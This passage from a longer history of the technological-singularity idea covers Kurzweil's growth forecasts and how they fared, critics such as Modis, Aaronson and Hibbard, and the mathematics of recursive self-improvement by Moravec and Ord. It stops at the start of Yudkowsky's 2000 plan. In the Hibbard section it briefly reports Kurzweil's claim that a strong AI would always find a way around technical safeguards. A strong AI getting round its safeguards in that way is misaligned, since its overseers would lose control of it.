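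Kurzweil also wrote that the world would make another twenty years of progress in fourteen years, and the same again in seven. In *Appendix L*, the historian Michael Bess continues the sequence and objects that this reasoning soon becomes absurd. If the intervals kept halving, as in Chalmers's speed explosion, progress would become infinite in 2028. But if the rate of progress doubled every ten years, the intervals would be about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. They would keep shrinking, but their total would grow without limit, so progress would never become infinite at a fixed date. Bess's objection therefore applies to Kurzweil's wording but not to exponential growth itself.

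### Successive S-curves

Kurzweil accepted that no single technique grows exponentially forever. Each follows an S-curve, and as it nears its limit, money moves to a replacement, which starts a new S-curve above the old one. Together the curves approximate one long exponential. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 but did not think this would stop the longer trend.

His main evidence was the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from the 20th century. They used five kinds of hardware: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. The trend began long before Moore's law and continued through four changes of hardware, which is good evidence that it doesn't depend on one technique, but weaker evidence that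 the next replacement will arrive on time. Kurzweil expected that replacement to be three-dimensional circuits, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes. In 2026 nearly all computing still uses silicon integrated circuits, although manufacturers stack memory chips in layers.

Kurzweil fitted a double exponential to the data, in which the doubling time itself gets shorter. His formula predicts a gain in computing per dollar of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023. In his 2024 book he put the actual gain since 2005 at about 11,200 times, or a doubling every 16 months. Growth was still exponential, but the doubling time, which had shortened throughout the 20th century, had become longer again. As late as April 2008, in The Christian Science Monitor's *Expect exponential progress*, he was forecasting a further billionfold gain within 25 years, which would need a doubling every ten months.

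### From hardware to a mind

Kurzweil estimated the human brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023. The estimate is crude, but if computing power per dollar doubles every year, a tenfold error moves the date by only about three years.

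Kurzweil agreed that hardware alone would not produce a thinking machine, and he proposed to get the software by copying the brain's design. He expected researchers to scan brains at ever finer resolution and, by about 2030, to scan them from inside using billions of robots the size of blood cells travelling through the capillaries. They would build a mathematical model of each of the brain's several hundred regions, then simplify the models and run them on much faster circuits. The engineer Lloyd Watts had already built a model of part of the human auditory system that located and identified sounds in real time.

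Kurzweil thought understanding the brain's design was manageable because the genome is small. It holds about 800 million bytes, much of it repetitive, and he estimated that the brain's initial design would fit into 100 million bytes or fewer, about the size of a word processor. The genome's size limits how much information the design contains, apart from what the cell itself contributes. But it doesn't show that people can understand the design, because short instructions can produce behaviour that is very hard to work out. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, argued in 2011 that each advance in neuroscience reveals further complexity, which slows progress. Kurzweil replied with the genome argument. AI Impacts noted that Kurzweil never measured software progress in years, so nobody could tell whether the software would be ready when the hardware was.

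Copying the brain has gone slowly. In 2024 scientists published the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion. Developers instead produced AI software by training neural networks on huge collections of text. Kurzweil had mentioned a similar approach in 2001. He expected computers to be able to read and model documents by the second decade of the century, after which people could have them read all the world's literature, but he considered brain scanning the more compelling route. He was wrong about which method would work first. Still, training on text needs vast amounts of computing, so he was right that growing hardware would make some method work.

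### A merger, dated 2045

The date of 2045 also comes from hardware. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation, in which $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. If the world then spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, each year's purchases add 10²⁶ calculations per second, about the capacity of all human brains together. Kurzweil did not yet call that the Singularity. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations per second, so a year's purchases add a billion times the capacity of humanity, which he thought would be disruptive enough. The choice of a billion does not follow from the calculation, and a threshold of a million would bring the date forward by several years.

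Kurzweil expected strong AI by 2029 and the Singularity sixteen years later, whereas Vinge thought the transition might take only hours. In *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil*, a public online conversation in June 2002, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked Kurzweil how he could reconcile his two dates. Kurzweil answered that one machine of human ability would not transform history at once, and that many more would have to follow, improve and combine with nanotechnology. Vinge thought it possible that the second and third generations of such machines would arrive within weeks.

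This reflects a different view of recursive self-improvement. Kurzweil expected machines to redesign themselves faster and faster, but he thought his curve already predicted this, because machines would take over when change became too fast for human engineers. In a comment on Aaronson's (2008) review, *The Singularity Is Far*, Yudkowsky complained that Kurzweil gave self-improving AI no role except to keep technology on the curve he had already drawn. The complaint is strong because human researchers produced the past trend, and Kurzweil gave no mechanism that would hold machine researchers to it. They might go faster, or run into obstacles and go slower.

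Growth stays smooth and finite throughout Kurzweil's Singularity, so it is not a discontinuity in the technical sense. It looks like a rupture only to people who remain as they are. He expected most people to keep up by merging with their machines, beginning with tiny robots in the brain's capillaries. He therefore saw the new intelligence as human, and thought people who declined to merge would find it a "transcendent servant". Vinge was less sure that a human origin was reassuring. In the chat, he said people have so much "bloody baggage" that he did not know whom to trust as the first godlike human.

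### Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics

Kurzweil expected the merger to come from three overlapping revolutions, which he abbreviated as GNR. Genetics would let people reprogram their biology, slow ageing and live long enough to benefit from what followed. Nanotechnology would let them rebuild bodies and brains molecule by molecule, and supply the brain scanners and the links between neurons and computers. "Robotics" was his name for strong AI, which he considered the most important of the three.

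The three depend on each other. Kurzweil expected nanotechnology to produce the brain scans needed for strong AI, but strong AI might be needed to design the nanotechnology. In the 2002 chat, he said it was hard to tell which would come first. AI has since advanced quickly without the scanners, while the nanotechnology he described has barely begun. Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley had disputed whether its central device was possible.

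AI can become superhuman without any robots in people's brains, but most people cannot merge with it as Kurzweil described unless the nanotechnology works. Surgeons have implanted electrodes that let a small number of paralysed people control computers or produce speech, but this is far from extending a healthy person's intelligence. If strong AI arrives by 2029 and the nanotechnology does not follow, the result will look more like Vinge's first route, with machines separate from people, than like Kurzweil's merger.

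### The milestones, and Modis's objections

Kurzweil plotted milestones from the origin of life to the Web to show that acceleration is older than computers. He put each event's age on one axis and the time until the next event on the other, both on logarithmic scales, and the points fell close to a straight line. Critics suspected that he had picked events to fit the trend. He answered with fifteen lists from different sources, including *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, which showed the same trend with more scatter.

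The physicist Theodore Modis had assembled these fifteen lists, including two of his own, and condensed them into 28 "canonical milestones", but he became one of Kurzweil's sharpest critics. He objected that choosing milestones is a matter of judgement and that nobody can yet rank recent events fairly against the origin of life or the control of fire. He also rejected the extrapolation, arguing that nothing in nature grows exponentially forever and that an S-curve fitted his milestones equally well. The curve's midpoint lay close to the present, so important changes should soon start to become less frequent. Modis also thought Kurzweil and his followers neglected ordinary scientific practice, such as defining terms precisely and estimating uncertainties.

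Kurzweil generally replied to such objections that an S-curve describes a single technique, while the sequence of techniques continues until it nears the physical limits of computing, which he did not expect it to reach this century. That is a fair answer for computing, where he could point to four changes of hardware, but a weaker one for history as a whole, where there is only one case to examine.

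Using many lists doesn't remove the bias their makers share, which is that people remember the recent past in more detail. If a historian picks about as many events from the last hundred years as from the nine hundred before that, and as many again from the nine thousand before those, the gaps between events will grow in proportion to their age. The chart will then show a straight line whatever the true pace of change was. The same chart drawn in 1800 would have shown history speeding up towards 1800.

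The line also has the wrong shape for Kurzweil's theory. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, converted the gaps between Modis's milestones into rates and found that they fit a hyperbola almost perfectly, rather than an exponential. The rate in year t is about 2.054/(2029 − t) milestones per year, which is one per thousand years around the year 29, one per century around 1829, and infinite in 2029. Kurzweil had printed a hyperbola a few pages after his charts to explain what a mathematical singularity is, but did not notice that his data followed one. Korotayev does not expect anything infinite in 2029 and thinks the date more likely marks the point where change begins to slow.

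Between 2000 and the start of 2026, the formula predicts nearly five milestones on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Capable AI may turn out to be one, but it is hard to name four others. Either the slowdown has started, as Modis and Korotayev expected, or the earlier pattern came largely from how people choose milestones.

### Two reviewers

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson shared many of Kurzweil's values, and said he would press a button to end disease and death. But he saw progress as a few fragile victories against stupidity and greed rather than a steady march, and he thought transport and energy had slowed down. He also distrusted predictions of when unsolved problems would be solved, because researchers in his field can often state a problem exactly and still have no idea how far away the solution is. If forced to guess, he said, he would expect human-level AI to take many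 more centuries or even millennia.

Yudkowsky replied that not knowing how to build something is different from knowing that it is far off. He wrote that when powered flight was five years away, it still looked fifty years away or impossible. Aaronson's argument gave good grounds for wide uncertainty, but not for a guess of centuries, which now looks far too long.

Another of Aaronson's arguments has held up better. He doubted that people would find future minds as incomprehensible as dogs find people. Above a low threshold, any computer can simulate any other, only more slowly, and he suspected that minds are similar. If so, people could follow a superhuman mind's history by playing it in extreme slow motion. The argument supports Kurzweil against Vinge, although following that history could take too long to be of practical use.

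Bill Hibbard, another computer scientist, worried about safety. In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* (2005), he observed that the book describes dangerous scenarios in detail for genetic engineering and nanotechnology but not for AI. Kurzweil had written that AI would reflect human values "because it will be us". Hibbard asked who "us" would be, and expected it to be the rich and powerful. He noted that Kurzweil wanted AI to develop in an open market, yet opposed publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus.

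In the book, Kurzweil wrote that no purely technical strategy could control a strong AI, because the greater intelligence would always find a way around it. Hibbard replied that designers could build machines that do not want to get around their safeguards. Much of the later work on AI alignment has this goal, though nobody yet knows how to achieve it reliably.

### The forecasts so far

Kurzweil has rated his forecasts as much more accurate than outside judges have. In 2010 he reviewed 147 forecasts for 2009 from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and counted 86 percent as correct or essentially correct. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong later asked volunteers to judge the book's forecasts. They rated a little under half of those for 2009 and about a quarter of those for 2019 as true or weakly true.

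The following forecasts come mostly from the 2001 essay and the 2005 book.

| Forecast | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer reaches 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second | 2010 | Two or three years late |
| $1,000 buys the same | About 2023 | Missed by a factor of 30 or more |
| Computers read and model documents on their own | 2010s | Roughly right |
| Drugs let people eat freely without gaining weight | 2008 to 2013 | Missed |
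| Life expectancy rises by over a year each year | About 2011 | Missed |
| Software models of human intelligence work well | Mid-2020s | Largely right, but not by copying the brain |
| Nanotechnology makes almost any product cheaply | 2020s | No sign of it |
| A machine passes the Turing test | 2029 | Depends on the test |

Kurzweil's forecast of how much computing $1,000 would buy can already be checked against real hardware. In late 2022 the chip company Nvidia began selling a graphics card for $1,599, or roughly $1,000 in 2001 money. It performs about 8 × 10¹³ standard calculations per second, or about 7 × 10¹⁴ at the low precision that many neural networks can use. Kurzweil's formula predicted those speeds for 2016 and 2019, so hardware was three to seven years behind schedule, which is a good result for a forecast made two decades earlier.

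The medical forecasts were much less accurate. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, said that in fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil told him it would take five to ten years. The first of the current highly effective weight-loss drugs reached American patients in 2021, and these drugs work mainly by reducing appetite. In *celebrating*, a selection of essays for the book's fifteenth anniversary, Kurzweil (2020) reprinted his 2001 forecast that within a decade life expectancy would be rising by more than a year each year. In the United States, it rose by about two years between 2000 and 2024.

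Kurzweil expected medicine to speed up because biology was becoming an information technology. The work that deals only with information did speed up, and the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to less than $1,000 two decades later. But a new drug also has to work in the human body, and testing this takes years of trials, which faster computers have so far shortened very little. His law has predicted computing and AI fairly well but has failed where progress also depends on slow physical experiments.

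### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, publicly bet Kurzweil $10,000 that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, asks whether a machine can pass for a person in a typed conversation. The loser's money goes to a charity the winner chooses. Kapor argued that human intelligence depends on having a body, emotions and a lifetime of experience, which a machine could not pick up from text. Kurzweil answered that engineers would copy the brain's methods and that the machine could learn the rest by reading.

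Under the terms, three judges each interview four candidates, one machine and three people, for two hours apiece. The machine must convince at least two of the judges that it is human. Each judge also ranks the candidates by how human they seem, and the machine's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported a much shorter test. Their 284 participants held five-minute typed conversations with a person and a machine at the same time, then decided which was the person. Random guessing would pick the machine half the time. Participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73 percent of the time when it had instructions to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, and 36 percent of the time without that persona. They picked Meta's LLaMa 3.1, with the same persona instructions, 56 percent of the time.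 They picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's words back into questions, 23 percent of the time.

GPT-4.5 clearly passed a five-minute test, since it seemed human more often than the actual humans did. But the results also show how little such a test requires. ELIZA understands nothing and still won almost a quarter of its games, and changing the instructions doubled GPT-4.5's success. Another 2025 experiment, by Sharon Temtsin and colleagues, set no time limit and followed Turing's description more closely. All but one of the participants correctly identified the machine. The experiment used an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, so the model, the lack of a time limit or both may explain the different result.

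Kapor's two-hour interviews are 24 times as long as those GPT-4.5 passed, which gives a judge time to check for consistent memories and set unusual problems. The hardest part for current models may be hiding their strengths, because no person can answer expert questions on law, chemistry and Finnish grammar within seconds. Kurzweil could therefore lose the bet even if a machine surpassed people at most intellectual work. With three years left, his chances look much better than most AI researchers would have given him in 2002.

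### What changed in 2024

Kurzweil kept his main dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He still expects AI to exceed human intelligence by the end of the 2020s and to become far superior in the 2030s. He predicts that by 2045 people will connect their brains directly to AI and increase their intelligence a millionfold. He still thinks tiny robots in the capillaries will make the connection, and he still expects them in the 2030s.

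By 2024, Kurzweil had changed his account of how machines become intelligent. He now gives large neural networks most of the role he had given to brain scanning, and he attributes their success to cheaper computing. He also gave AI safety some of the attention that Hibbard had found missing, including the problem of machines that pursue goals their makers did not intend, though he remains an optimist. In 2001 he had expected medicine to add a year of life expectancy per year by 2011. He has since moved that date back about 19 years, to around 2030, and limited the forecast to people who look after their health carefully.

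## The equations of Moravec, Kurzweil and Vinge, 1999 to 2003

Vinge's 1993 paper describes a runaway feedback loop, in which each generation of machines arrives sooner than the last, but it contains no equations. Hans Moravec wrote some in 1999, discussed them with Vinge and Kurzweil, and revised them in 2003. The three men wanted to know whether such a loop leads to a mathematical singularity, where the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, or only to very fast growth. The answer depends on small changes in the assumptions. One assumption, how long each pass around the loop takes, got little attention until the philosopher Toby Ord examined it in August 2026.

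### Solomonoff's example

In Chalmers's speed explosion, computer speed doubles after two years, then one year, then six months and so on, so all the doublings fit within four years. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses the same numbers and credits the example to Ray Solomonoff. Solomonoff's own model was about money and had no fixed sequence of doublings. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) let c be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and x the computing power that a dollar buys, with both starting at 1.

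dc/dt = Rx

d(log x)/dt = Ac

R is the yearly spending on machine researchers. Solomonoff chose A so that x doubles every four years as long as c stays at 1. Once the machines equal the human community, c is 2 and a doubling takes two years. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives a single equation for the community:

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because of the c² term, c becomes infinite at a finite date. Solomonoff guessed that ten thousand machines with the computing power of a human brain would cost $100 billion in 1985 and $100 million forty years later. If people spent $10 million a year on them from then on, c would become infinite about 11 years later, around 2036. This estimate covered only the hardware. He thought the general theory of problem solving that the machines also needed could be one to fifty years away.

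Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity, because infinities in science usually mean that the equations have stopped being valid. He predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He had the least trust in the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, because that had always required new technologies, and he had only "a faith based on performance of the past" that more would be discovered.

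### Moravec's derivation

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, left money out. He let W be the world's knowledge and V the speed of computers, and assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies speed:

V = exp(W)

He reasoned that independent inventions multiply each other's effects. If a programmer finds a method that needs half the computation, and an engineer designs a chip that does twice the computation with the same parts, the combined gain is fourfold.

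When a constant number of people do all the work, knowledge grows steadily, so dW/dt = 1, W = t and V = exp(t). This is an ordinary Moore's law. If computers do all the work, knowledge grows in proportion to their speed:

dW/dt = V = exp(W)

exp(−W) dW = dt

−exp(−W) = t

V = exp(W) = −1/t

Here, t = 0 is the moment of the singularity, so earlier times are negative. Speed is 1 at t = −1, 10 at t = −0.1 and 1,000 at t = −0.001.

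Moravec thought a mixture was most realistic, with people working at a steady pace while computers gradually overtake them. Then dW/dt = 1 + V, which gives V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1). Early on, this curve is almost indistinguishable from Moore's law, so a chart of computer speeds would give very little warning if Moravec's assumptions were right. If computers double in speed every eighteen months at first, they contribute 1 percent as much as people do ten years before the singularity. About five years before it, they contribute 10 percent as much, and speed is growing only a tenth faster than on the old trend. The machines' contribution equals the people's eighteen months before the singularity.

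Moravec called V = exp(W), in which computing speed V is an exponential function of knowledge W, "surely too optimistic". New knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect, and searching a growing stock of knowledge takes computing power. So he weakened the assumption to see when the singularity would disappear. There was still a singularity with V = exp(√W), but not with V = W, where speed is proportional to knowledge and growth is exponential. To his surprise, V = W² also produced a singularity. He could justify the square by supposing that the number of computers and the power of each both grow in proportion to knowledge. Adding a constant human contribution gives dW/dt = 1 + W², so W = tan(t), which is infinite at t = π/2.

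### Kurzweil's objection

Somewhere between W and W², then, exponential growth turns into a singularity. Kurzweil doubted that real knowledge grows fast enough to cross the line. In a discussion with Moravec and Vinge that Sandberg quotes, he said it was hard to justify on theoretical grounds a growth rate equal to knowledge raised to any power above 1. He preferred a logarithm. If the number of internet users doubles, he argued, the internet does not become twice as valuable to him, and its value to each user rises only with the logarithm of their number. With n users, the total value is therefore n log n, not the n² of a popular rule called Metcalfe's law. Applied to knowledge or technology A, the same reasoning gives

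dA/dt = kA log A

Dividing by A shows that log A grows at a constant percentage rate, so log A is exponential and A is a double exponential. If A starts at 10 and its logarithm doubles every decade, A goes to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. A is still finite at every date.

Kurzweil also objected that a finite world could hardly produce infinite knowledge. That is true, but it doesn't favour his equation, since a double exponential also soon outgrows any finite world. He had better evidence in his charts of the history of computing, where he saw double-exponential growth, though the doubling time has lengthened since he published them.

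His earlier model, from 2001, had a different weakness. It assumes that knowledge grows in proportion to itself and to the resources devoted to computing, and that those resources grow exponentially on their own. Sandberg asked why the resources would not grow faster as knowledge did, and said that any such feedback would give the model a singularity. That is slightly too strong, because if resources grew only with the logarithm of knowledge, the result would be Kurzweil's later equation, which has no singularity. But if they grew as knowledge to the power of 0.01, the model would have one.

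### How close the two outcomes lie

In October 2003 Moravec replaced his old equations with simpler ones. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, first wrote the exponent as (n + 1)/n, so that a large n means an exponent barely above 1. Starting from x = 1,

dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n) gives x = (n/(n − t))^n

which is infinite at t = n. An exponent of 2 puts the singularity at t = 1, an exponent of 1.1 at t = 10, and an exponent of 1.01 at t = 100. It recedes as the exponent approaches 1, but disappears only when the exponent is exactly 1.

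Next he tried Kurzweil's kind of equation. The equation dx/dt = x(1 + log x) has the solution exp(exp(t) − 1), a double exponential without a singularity. Squaring the bracket changes the solution to exp(t/(1 − t)), which becomes infinite at t = 1. All four equations in this table start at the same value and the same rate of growth.

| Time | dx/dt = x | dx/dt = x^1.1 | dx/dt = x(1 + log x) | dx/dt = x(1 + log x)² |
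|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 1.91 | 2.72 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.87 | 5.57 | infinite |
| 2 | 7.39 | 9.31 | 595 | no value |
| 5 | 148 | 1,024 | about 10^64 | no value |
| 10 | 22,026 | infinite | about 10^9,565 | no value |

Of the two middle equations, only x^1.1 has a singularity, but it stays far behind the double exponential for nearly the whole period. It pulls ahead less than 10^−955 of a time unit before t = 10. A formula that reaches infinity is therefore not necessarily ahead at any level that could matter to people.

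Moravec squared the bracket, but any power above 1 brings the singularity back. Multiplying the bracket by 1 + log(1 + log x) instead gives a triple exponential, which has no singularity. Raising this new factor to a power above 1 produces a singularity again. The pattern repeats because substituting u = 1 + log x turns each equation into the simpler one before it. In 1999 Moravec had supposed that growth just short of a singularity would be too fast to compute, but in 2003 he had an endless series of computable examples.

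### The test for a singularity

One test covers all these cases. Suppose growth depends only on the present level, so that dA/dt = f(A), and f(A) is always positive. Climbing a small distance dA then takes the time dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If the integral converges, meaning that the total is finite, A reaches infinity at time t*. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. Take f(A) = A², starting at 1:

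∫ dA/A², from 1 to ∞, = 1

The singularity comes after one unit of time. If instead f(A) = A log A and A starts at 10, the time to reach a level A is log(log A) − log(log 10). Growing from 10 to 10^100 takes about 4.6 units, and growing from there to 10^10,000 takes another 4.6, as does each further hundredfold increase in the number of zeros. The total time grows without limit, so the singularity never comes.

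Growth is super-exponential if it eventually overtakes every exponential, which only requires f(A)/A to grow without limit. Economists usually choose f(A) = kA^r, where r measures the returns. With that formula, growth is exponential at r = 1 and reaches infinity at a finite date for any r above 1, so all super-exponential growth ends in a singularity. Kurzweil's A log A grows faster than A but eventually slower than A^r for any r above 1, and it produces super-exponential growth without a singularity. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) also distinguishes growth that reaches infinity at a finite date from growth that is faster than exponential but does not.

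The gap could be too narrow to matter, but Ord thinks growth could fall within it if the two factors have separate causes. For example, A could be the number of AI researchers, and each one's productivity could grow with the logarithm of A because they learn from each other. Ord came up with this example himself and later found that Kurzweil had used the same argument. He concedes that growth could easily fall outside the gap if researchers duplicate work or ideas become harder to find.

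Measurements can't settle whether the integral converges without an assumption about the formula for f(A), because convergence depends on levels of A that nobody has reached yet. Suppose A, some measure of AI, grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. Someone who assumes a power law would expect a singularity. But if the monthly growth rate keeps rising by 10 percentage points, A grows roughly as exp(0.05t²), which is finite at every date.

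### Generation time

All the equations so far treat improvement as continuous, as if each small improvement to a machine immediately made it a slightly better designer. In practice, someone has to design, manufacture and install a chip, or train and test a model, before it can contribute to the next one. Ord therefore models improvement in rounds and calls the length of a round the generation time.

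The difference is large even in the simplest case. With dA/dt = A² and a start at 1, the continuous equation reaches infinity at t = 1. If improvement comes in rounds of one time unit, each adding A² to A, the sequence is

1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442, …

At t = 1, A is 2. The number of digits in A roughly doubles each round, so A still grows double exponentially. But it cannot reach infinity by any date, because only finitely many rounds fit in before then and each adds a finite amount. The same holds for any f(A), however steep.

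A singularity therefore needs rounds that get shorter. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth round and ΔAₙ the gain it brings. Ord's theorem is:

A has a singularity if and only if ΣTₙ converges and ΣΔAₙ diverges to infinity.

The first half, the "Zeno condition", is that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. The second half, the "boundlessness condition", is that the gains add up to more than any limit. Both are necessary. If the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if each round multiplies A by 2^A. But if the nth round takes 1/n^1.01, infinitely many rounds fit into about 101 time units, and a gain of 1/n per round is enough for a singularity, even though those gains add up to only about 14 over the first million rounds.

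Moravec had come close to this result. Ord credits him with noticing that a singularity occurs if the nth generation of machines works n² times as fast as the first, but not if it works only n times as fast. If each generation takes 1/n² as long as the first, all the generations together take about 1.64 times as long as the first.

Rounds probably can't keep getting shorter. *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* estimates that one round of building the next AI model takes weeks to months. If no round in the two-year, one-year, six-month sequence can take less than three months, the first four doublings still take 45 months and make the researchers 16 times as fast. The fifth takes three months instead of six weeks, so after four years they are 32 times as fast instead of infinitely fast. From then on, their speed grows exponentially, by a factor of 16 each year. They are 512 times as fast after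 five years and more than 500 million times as fast after ten.

If the gains per round also grow, growth can be extremely fast even if rounds have a minimum length. If each three-month round doubles the number of zeros in A, then A goes from 10 to 10^64 in eighteen months. Its doubling time shrinks towards zero, although every round takes three months. People who track only doubling times could easily mistake this for the approach to a singularity. Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times.

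Ord concludes that super-exponential growth without a singularity, a curiosity in the continuous equations, becomes the default. The theorem is simple arithmetic and hard to dispute, but his claim that generation times have a minimum is empirical. He points out that some loops are already very short, since an AI system can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but he expects those gains to run out quickly if the model doesn't change. Training a better model takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-printing technology takes decades. This argument is persuasive, but it leaves the length of the minimum open. If each doubling took a day, speed would grow by a factor of about 10^110 in a year, and some other limit would stop the process long before the lack of a singularity became noticeable.

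### The growth model in recent work

Most recent models of recursive self-improvement start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain economic growth. It belongs to what economists call semi-endogenous growth theory:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology.
- L is the number of researchers.
- δ is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ, at most 1, allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast.
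- β, above 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find as technology advances.

With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent of A is below 1 and technology grows more slowly than exponentially. In Jones's account, technology has grown exponentially because the population has too.

AI changes the model by making researchers out of technology. Let A now be the efficiency of AI software, and C the computing power available for research. Running twice as efficiently, the same computers can host twice as many AI researchers, so L = CA. Substituting gives

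dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays constant, the exponent is r = 1 + λ − β, and growth is super-exponential whenever λ is greater than β, meaning that extra researchers add more to progress than the growing difficulty of ideas takes away. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.3, r is 1.2. If A starts out growing at a continuous rate of 100 percent a year, Moravec's formula puts the singularity five years later. With β = 0.7 instead, r is 0.8, and A eventually grows only as the fifth power of time. The result depends on two numbers that are hard to measure, and economists' estimates of research returns imply values of r both above and below 1.

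*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds feedback between research sectors, as well as an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. In its simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere bring a singularity within six years.

Ord notes that the basic model describes growing efficiency, not growing intelligence. Its machines do the same research as before, in larger numbers. He regards it as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also spend their time making AI more intelligent. But the continuous equation leaves out the minimum length of a round, which would slow growth.

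The economist Phil Trammell found another problem with the standard models. In these models, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, so enough researchers could make it arbitrarily fast. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes with today's tools, because they would have to find, install and test improvements several times over. Progress then depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the means of dividing up their work and combining the results.

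Trammell distinguishes three cases. If those means improve at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows, the standard result holds. If they improve more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. He still thinks automating research will probably produce an explosion. Copies of one AI system can share code and results without years of training, so the switch from human to machine researchers could cause a large one-time jump in the number that can usefully work at once. But he warns that the ceiling would remain and may eventually limit progress again. Nobody has yet measured which case applies. Trammell suggests giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same research problem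 for a fixed time and seeing when adding more stops helping.

### Why nobody expects infinity

Ord doubts that anyone working on these models believes a real quantity will become infinite. Computing needs matter and energy, and Sandberg cites a physical limit of about 10^43 bits for the information in an object one metre across that weighs one kilogram. A terabyte drive holds about 10^13 bits, which is about a hundred doublings below that limit. At three months each, those doublings would take 25 years. Practical limits may come much sooner, and Ord lists the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network and the information in the available training data. An intelligence explosion could stop at any of these, far below the most intelligent machine that physics allows.

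He expects that AI progress might go through several phases. At first, people do the research and AI improves exponentially. As machines take over, the rounds of research get shorter and growth becomes super-exponential. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again at a much higher rate, until it nears a ceiling and levels off. The second phase, which a hyperbola could describe well, might be short but could cover many orders of magnitude of improvement.

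A measured quantity could reach infinity without anything impossible happening. If A is the average time a machine works between mistakes, it becomes infinite when the machine stops making mistakes, and a chart of its accuracy would show 100 percent on that date. Similarly, Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists needed decades to establish that it came from the choice of coordinates. Ord gives a similar warning about time horizons, a popular measure of AI based on how long a task takes a person. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but the machine might still lack other abilities, such as creativity or learning from a few examples.

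The models are still useful for showing which assumptions matter, such as whether adding researchers makes up for ideas getting harder to find, how short a round can become, and how much work can be done at once. They cannot show that slower growth would be safe. If AI made research ten times as fast but left the shape of the curve unchanged, growth would not even be super-exponential, let alone reach a singularity, but every year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace.

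## The Singularity Institute's plan to build a self-improving AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky set out to cause the Singularity that Vinge, Good and Kurzweil forecast. On 1 January 2000, aged twenty, he published *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), a long document about how to change the future. People who shared his goal called themselves Singularitarians. The word had appeared in 1991 for anyone who believed in the concept, but by 2000 it meant someone who worked to bring the Singularity about.

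### A race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky aimed to create at least one mind beyond the human level, with enough power to prevent a catastrophe. He most feared a war fought with molecular nanotechnology, which he thought could kill everyone. He guessed that, at the current pace and if none of the others came first, nanotechnology would arrive around 2010, AI around 2020, and the copying of a human mind into a computer around 2040. Without intervention, the weapons would come ten years before the AI that might stop people from using them. He thought extra money and programmers could bring AI forward by ten years, but that nobody could bring mind copying forward by thirty. He therefore set a target of 2010 for AI, though he preferred 2005.

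The case for hurrying depended on when nanotechnology would arrive, and he had recently moved that date earlier because of reported breakthroughs and large investments. Nobody has built such weapons as of 2026, so the deadline was at least sixteen years too early.

Yudkowsky believed a mind was too complex for any one team to write, so he wanted a whole industry to write most of it. Companies would adopt free, open-source AI tools because these made software cheaper to develop, and their improvements would bring the tools closer to a real mind. His model was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had produced original results in circuit design and game-playing. The main stages were these:

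| Stage | What it would provide | Timetable |
|---|---|---|
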